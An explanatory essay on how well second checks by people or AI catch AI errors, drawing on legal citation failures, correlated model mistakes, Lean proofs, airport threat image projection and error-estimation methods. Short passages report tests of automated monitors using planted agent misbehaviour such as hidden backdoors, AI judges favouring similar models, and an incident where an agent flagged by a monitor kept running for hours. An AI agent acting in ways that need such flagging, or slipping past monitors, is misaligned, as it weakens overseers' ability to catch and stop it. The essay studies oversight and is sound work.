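In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI to help write an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second law firm, who didn't know where the material had come from. They put it into a brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the dispute found the argument persuasive at first and discovered the problem only when he tried to read the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

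These lawyers all had the expertise to catch the errors, since anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute whether a case exists. The second lawyer seems to have treated the first one's work as already checked, as happens with rubber-stamped approvals in hospitals and banks. We only know about the failures, so these cases do not show how often a second lawyer catches an invented citation before a document reaches the court.

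A real case that doesn't support the argument is much harder to catch than an invented one. The reviewer has to read the decision, understand it and check whether a later court overturned it. A second lawyer from another field might confirm that all 27 cases exist and still miss that the most important one is no longer good law.

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) shows how little general intelligence and web access make up for missing expertise. Specialists wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

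Suppose an AI answers such a question and two people must confirm its answer by each working out their own. The table assumes that their errors are independent and that a person who errs is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options.

| Who confirms | Correct AI answers approved | Wrong AI answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 42% | 1.4% |
| Two skilled non-experts | 12% | 4.8% |

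The non-experts would block nearly nine in ten correct answers, which would make the AI useless to them. Organisations are unlikely to tolerate that for long, so the reviewers would probably stop working out the answers themselves and approve whatever seems reasonable, which would let persuasive mistakes through again.

Even the two experts would block most of the correct answers. If the AI is more accurate than its reviewers, many of their disagreements with it will come from their own mistakes. Reviewers could instead look for a specific fault in the AI's reasoning, since it is often easier to recognise a mistake once someone has pointed it out than to solve the whole problem.

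### Replacing the second person with an AI

An AI reviewer can process a million lines without fatigue, and it may have access to more technical knowledge than any available colleague. In breast screening, AI can already do many second readings. But when one AI reviews another's work, both may miss the same errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

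*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Buying the second AI from another supplier should therefore help only a little.

An AI reviewer's average accuracy can therefore be misleading. Suppose a model misses only 10% of ordinary coding errors but 60% of those made by a closely related model, because the two share misconceptions. A person who misses 40% of the related model's errors would be a better reviewer of its code, even if they did worse on an ordinary test. These numbers are invented, and neither study measured how often an AI reviewer approves another model's faulty code. But the risk is practical, since 47% of respondents in the survey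 Kerner describes said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents had written.

The Bun project used a reviewing agent that hadn't seen the author's reasoning and didn't produce the work, which removes one source of agreement. But both agents have the same training, so if the model hasn't learned that a Rust statement disappears from the finished product, neither agent will notice the problem.

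A person can also work with an AI critic, which points out possible faults and leaves the decision to the person. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique AI-written code. The critic caught more bugs than human reviewers paid to check the code, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer invented problems. In this experiment, the person helped mainly by preventing false vetoes rather than by finding more bugs.

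Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that its own AI reviewer raised the share of changes that received substantive comments from 16% to 54%. A person still had to approve each change. The AI found something to discuss in many changes that people had let through without comment, but the figures don't measure how many of those comments prevented a fault. A person who receives comments on half of all changes may also start to dismiss them too quickly, as some radiologists did with an AI's correct warnings.

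### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer program can provide a second check that isn't affected by fatigue or persuasive writing. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a small, well-tested program to verify every step. The program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the rules, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

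In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a certificate from Lean and that human experts have also read and understood it.

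Lean checks that the proof is valid, while the human readers check that the theorem it proves is really the conjecture. The conjecture concerns certain simple functions of many yes-or-no inputs. It states that if the output of such a function varies enough, at least one input must have a substantial effect on it, no matter how many inputs there are. If the Lean version accidentally allowed the required effect to shrink as the number of inputs grew, it would be an easy result that mathematicians have known for decades, and Lean would still certify a proof of it. Only someone who knows what the conjecture means would notice that the proof was of a different statement.

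Lean verifies thousands of small steps much more reliably than the human readers do, so they can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement, which are far shorter than the proof. A second person is useful again here, because there is little to read and the question is close to yes or no. Lean and the readers also use different methods, so a subtle gap in the logic and a badly worded theorem are unlikely to fool the same checker.

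Few other kinds of AI work allow such a complete check. Software can confirm that a cited court case exists, but not that it supports the lawyer's argument. It can run a program's tests, but these cover only the situations someone thought to include. Bun's tests all passed before the Rust version replaced the old one, but people later found 19 faults that the tests had missed.

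## How can an organisation tell whether its second check does anything?

An organisation can test its second check most directly by planting known errors and counting how many the second person catches after the first has missed them. Many airports test their baggage screeners with planted images. Records of vetoes, decision times and judgements made before people see the AI's answer can also reveal problems, but they don't prove that the second person stops mistakes, and how often two checkers agree is weaker evidence still.

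### Why agreement proves little

A pair of guards who agree less often can be much better at stopping false matches. Suppose the stadium's system produces 1,000 matches, 50 of them false. Two guards who confirm everything agree on all 1,000 and stop none of the false ones. If two careful guards each miss 20% of false matches and wrongly reject 5% of correct ones, and their errors are independent, they agree on only about 89% of matches but let just two false ones through.

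Agreement with the machine is just as ambiguous. Prison officials in Catalonia use an algorithm called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. The officials may have been rubber-stamping its ratings, or they may mostly have been agreeing with low-risk ratings, many of which were probably right. To find out whether people would notice an error, an organisation needs cases where it already knows the answer.

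### Planted threats at airports

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, and people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Software called threat image projection therefore inserts an old X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software planted it. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image. A message also appears if the screener misses a planted image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

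Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted images also tended to find more of the real items. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing people, or one year with the next, than for estimating how many real errors get through.

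One reason for the gap is that some planted images look artificial. Screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic in some way in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). For example, a bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. But this probably explains only a little of the gap. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a later experiment with 83 screeners, estimated that removing badly aligned images would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Real smugglers also choose where to hide things, whereas the software places images at random.

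Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per person to distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones with reasonable reliability, and about twice as many to meet the standard they recommend for scores that affect someone's job. The number rose as average scores passed 90%, because the screeners' results became too similar to tell apart. Scores may have improved partly because screeners had learned to recognise the images, so an organisation needs to keep replacing its planted errors.

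A small organisation would struggle to collect that many results. In the New Zealand supermarket trial, planting false matches equal to 3% of the 1,742 alerts would have added about 52, too few to assess even one employee. The company could still have pooled the results to see how its pairs performed overall. It could also have run a separate test session, but staff who know they are being tested probably check more carefully than usual.

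Researchers have planted bad behaviour in records of AI agents' work to see whether automated monitors catch it. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. The paper suggests planting flaws such as a code change with a hidden way into the system. It also suggests giving managers deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents, for instance about whether to release a model, and counting how many the managers reject.

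Planting errors that make a useful test is hard in complicated work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy that the test could not distinguish between the systems. Litvak made it harder partly by deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main result. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were omissions. A test of people who review AI-written code should therefore include missing safeguards as well as wrong lines, though nobody knows what mixture would match real mistakes.

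Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the AI's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes comparing how often a reviewer misses each kind. If a reviewer misses 15% of planted coding errors but 45% of the AI's own, the planted test understates the miss rate by a factor of three. At the stadium, the best test cases would be past matches that proved wrong, along with lookalikes that the system finds by searching photographs of people known to be innocent.

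### Fifty planted errors

To measure what a second person adds, both people must judge every planted error, even if the first rejects it. They must also work blind, and the software must cancel each planted match before anyone acts on it. Suppose a stadium plants 50 false matches among the guards' ordinary work over a season and gets these results:

| | Second guard caught it | Second guard missed it | Total |
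|---|---|---|---|
| First guard caught it | 31 | 4 | 35 |
| First guard missed it | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 34 | 16 | 50 |

The first guard missed 15 of the 50 errors (30%) and the second missed 16 (32%). If their misses were independent, about 5 errors would have got past both (50 × 0.30 × 0.32 = 4.8), but 12 did. The second guard caught only 3 of the 15 errors that the first had missed, when an independent guard with the same miss rate would have caught about 10. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.67 between their misses.

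If the two guards' misses were independent, an overlap this large would almost never occur by chance. But 15 misses by the first guard are too few to measure the second guard's contribution precisely. The second guard could plausibly catch anywhere from about 4% to 48% of what the first misses, so the stadium should keep adding results before it abandons the second check.

The stadium should also look at the 12 shared misses. If most came from blurred footage, better cameras or a rule against searching with poor images might help more than another guard. If most are clear pictures of lookalikes, the second guard could check ticket records instead of faces.

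A guard who rejected everything would score perfectly on this test, so the stadium also needs to plant correct matches and count how many the guard rejects. Buser and colleagues could not count false alarms, because the airport's system did not separate them from bags that screeners had stopped for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

An organisation can also use two blind checkers to roughly estimate how many real errors both missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

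Suppose one person finds 30 errors in a batch of AI outputs and another finds 24, of which 18 are the same. The first person found 18 of the second person's 24 errors, or 75%. If the first person also found 75% of all the errors, there must be 40 in total:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain.

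This works only if the errors that one person finds are no easier than average for the other. If both people find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. For example, of the 50 planted errors, one guard caught 35 and the other 34, with 31 in common, which gives an estimate of 38.4 errors in total. Together they had found 38, so the estimate would imply that almost none were left, but they had missed 12.

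The same problem affects counts of disease. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that a hospital doctor who records an infection in one database often reports it to another, so the two overlap too much and the estimated number of cases is too low. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that two sources alone are not enough to test whether they are independent. An organisation could have a third person check a sample blind, but that person may find the same cases hard.

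False vetoes, by contrast, raise the estimate. Suppose each person in the first example also rejects five correct outputs, with no overlap between the two sets. The lists grow to 35 and 29, still with 18 in common, and the estimate rises from 40 to 56. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in wildlife surveys, where a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that never turns up again. An organisation therefore has to confirm that each rejected output is wrong before using the formula.

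Software engineers have used overlap estimates for decades to decide whether to inspect a document again. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of these estimates on documents that professionals at NASA had inspected. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects, against which the researchers could check the estimates. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors, whereas dual confirmation has only two. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to check again, but a low one is little reassurance.

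### Vetoes and decision times

A second checker who never rejects anything may not be checking. Ghanem recommends comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong, and argues that someone who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. That is too strict when the reviewer has seen only a few cases. If 1% of the matches that reach the second guard are false, a run of 50 contains no false match 60% of the time, but a run of 300 contains none only 5% of the time. At that rate, a lack of false matches is very unlikely to explain why the chief of an FBI fingerprint unit had seen no verifier disagree in thousands of identifications.

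A reasonable veto rate doesn't prove much either. If two careful, independent guards check the same 1,000 matches in turn, the first passes 10 false matches and about 902 correct ones. The second then rejects 8 of the false matches and 45 of the correct ones, a veto rate of about 6%. A guard who rejected 6% of the matches at random would produce the same veto rate in the log but would stop fewer than one false match on average. The organisation needs a third person to examine the vetoes and record who was right.

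The organisation should also record errors found after the second check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log how serious each defect in AI-written work was, and whether someone found it during review, after review or once the product was in use. If the second reviewer rarely finds anything but defects keep turning up afterwards, the review is failing. A clean record is harder to interpret, since some errors are never found.

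Decision times can reveal checks that were too short to be careful. If a careful comparison takes at least 20 seconds and a guard's median time is four, the guard is not comparing faces properly. A long time doesn't prove that a check was careful, because the guard may have been answering the radio, and staff who learn that managers monitor decision times may wait before clicking. Times are more informative alongside planted errors, because the organisation can see whether guards miss more of them when they decide quickly.

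A check that happens while an AI system is already acting has to be accurate, and people also have to act on its warnings quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent's run.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

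An organisation can measure an AI's influence on people by having them record their own answer before they see the AI's. Agudo and colleagues tested this order with 150 people, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI also rated each case, and its rating contradicted the evidence in the last one. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

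However, much of the advantage disappeared when the first group then saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of them were right at that step, compared with 34% of the other group when they did the same, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 260 people, the two groups were again about equally accurate when they confirmed or changed the AI's wrong ratings. Few people adopted the AI's wrong rating. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did so, while 67 chose "medium". A guard who must say yes or no to a face match cannot choose a middle option, so the effect on dual confirmation could differ.

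The results suggest that an organisation should keep the checker's first answer, instead of letting the checker overwrite it, and send any disagreement with the AI to arbitration. Agudo and colleagues similarly recommend that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion and someone else settle any conflict. The organisation can also compare checkers' answers from before and after they see the AI's. If guards often switch from "different people" to "same person" after seeing the system's answer, and many of those switches are mistakes, automation bias is weakening the check.

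Blind checking is awkward with face recognition, because guards who see only flagged pairs already know the system's answer. A stadium would have to mix in pairs the system had rejected, much as a blind fingerprint verifier needs to see more than a colleague's matches. This adds work, so the stadium might do it for only a sample of cases.

### The harm avoided per hour

Once an organisation knows how many errors its second person catches, it can compare that person's time with other uses of the money:

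harm avoided per hour = (extra errors stopped × harm of each − extra correct outputs stopped × cost of each) ÷ extra hours

A second check should be judged only by the errors it catches that the existing checks would have missed. In Litvak's test, the best general AI model caught 71 of the 100 errors at about four cents each, while a commercial reviewing tool called Refine.ink caught 57 at about $8.77 each. But Refine.ink caught more of the errors that the best model missed than any other system did.

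Suppose a football league reviews 10,000 face matches a year, of which 200 are false, and its first guard misses 60 of those. A wrongful ban does €2,000 of harm, and wrongly rejecting a correct match costs €50. The league is considering three changes:

- A second guard spends three minutes on every match and, as in the planted test, catches a fifth of the first guard's misses.
- A second guard spends three minutes on each of the 1,000 matches with the poorest images, which include 36 of the 60 misses, and catches 6 of them.
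- The first guard spends an extra minute on every match checking ticket records, and misses 48 false matches instead of 60.

The table adds an assumed number of correct matches that each change would wrongly stop.

| Change | Extra hours | False matches stopped | Correct matches stopped | Harm avoided | Harm avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second guard on every match | 500 | 12 | 200 | €14,000 | €28 |
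| Second guard on selected matches | 50 | 6 | 40 | €10,000 | €200 |
| Better first check | 167 | 12 | 50 | €21,500 | €129 |

If an hour of a guard's time costs €30, putting a second guard on every match costs slightly more than it saves. With only 50 hours, the league should use the second guard on selected matches. With 167 hours, it should improve the first check, which avoids less harm per hour but more than twice as much in total. It could then add the second guard on selected matches, although there would be fewer errors left for that guard to catch.

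The ranking depends heavily on how correlated the guards' errors are, and also on how much harm a false match does. If the second guard caught 68% of the first guard's misses, as an independent guard with a 32% miss rate would, checking every match would avoid about €143 of harm per hour, more than the better first check. If each false match led to a wrongful arrest that did €50,000 of harm, having even the weak second guard check every match would avoid €1,180 of harm per hour, and the league could justify all three changes.

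If only selected cases get a second check, errors in the rest can be missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated selective review for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone met the study's target in 17 jurisdictions, while combining this with ordinary review met it in 25. The league should therefore send the second guard a random sample of the unselected matches as well. If that sample contains many false matches that the first guard confirmed, the league is selecting the wrong cases.

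Ghanem predicts that, when there are many AI actions to review, auditing a sample will catch more errors than having a person approve each one, because approval turns into rubber-stamping. Nobody has tested this directly. Ghanem would use sampling only for actions that are easy to undo or that an independent check can verify, since an audit may find a mistake only after the AI has acted.
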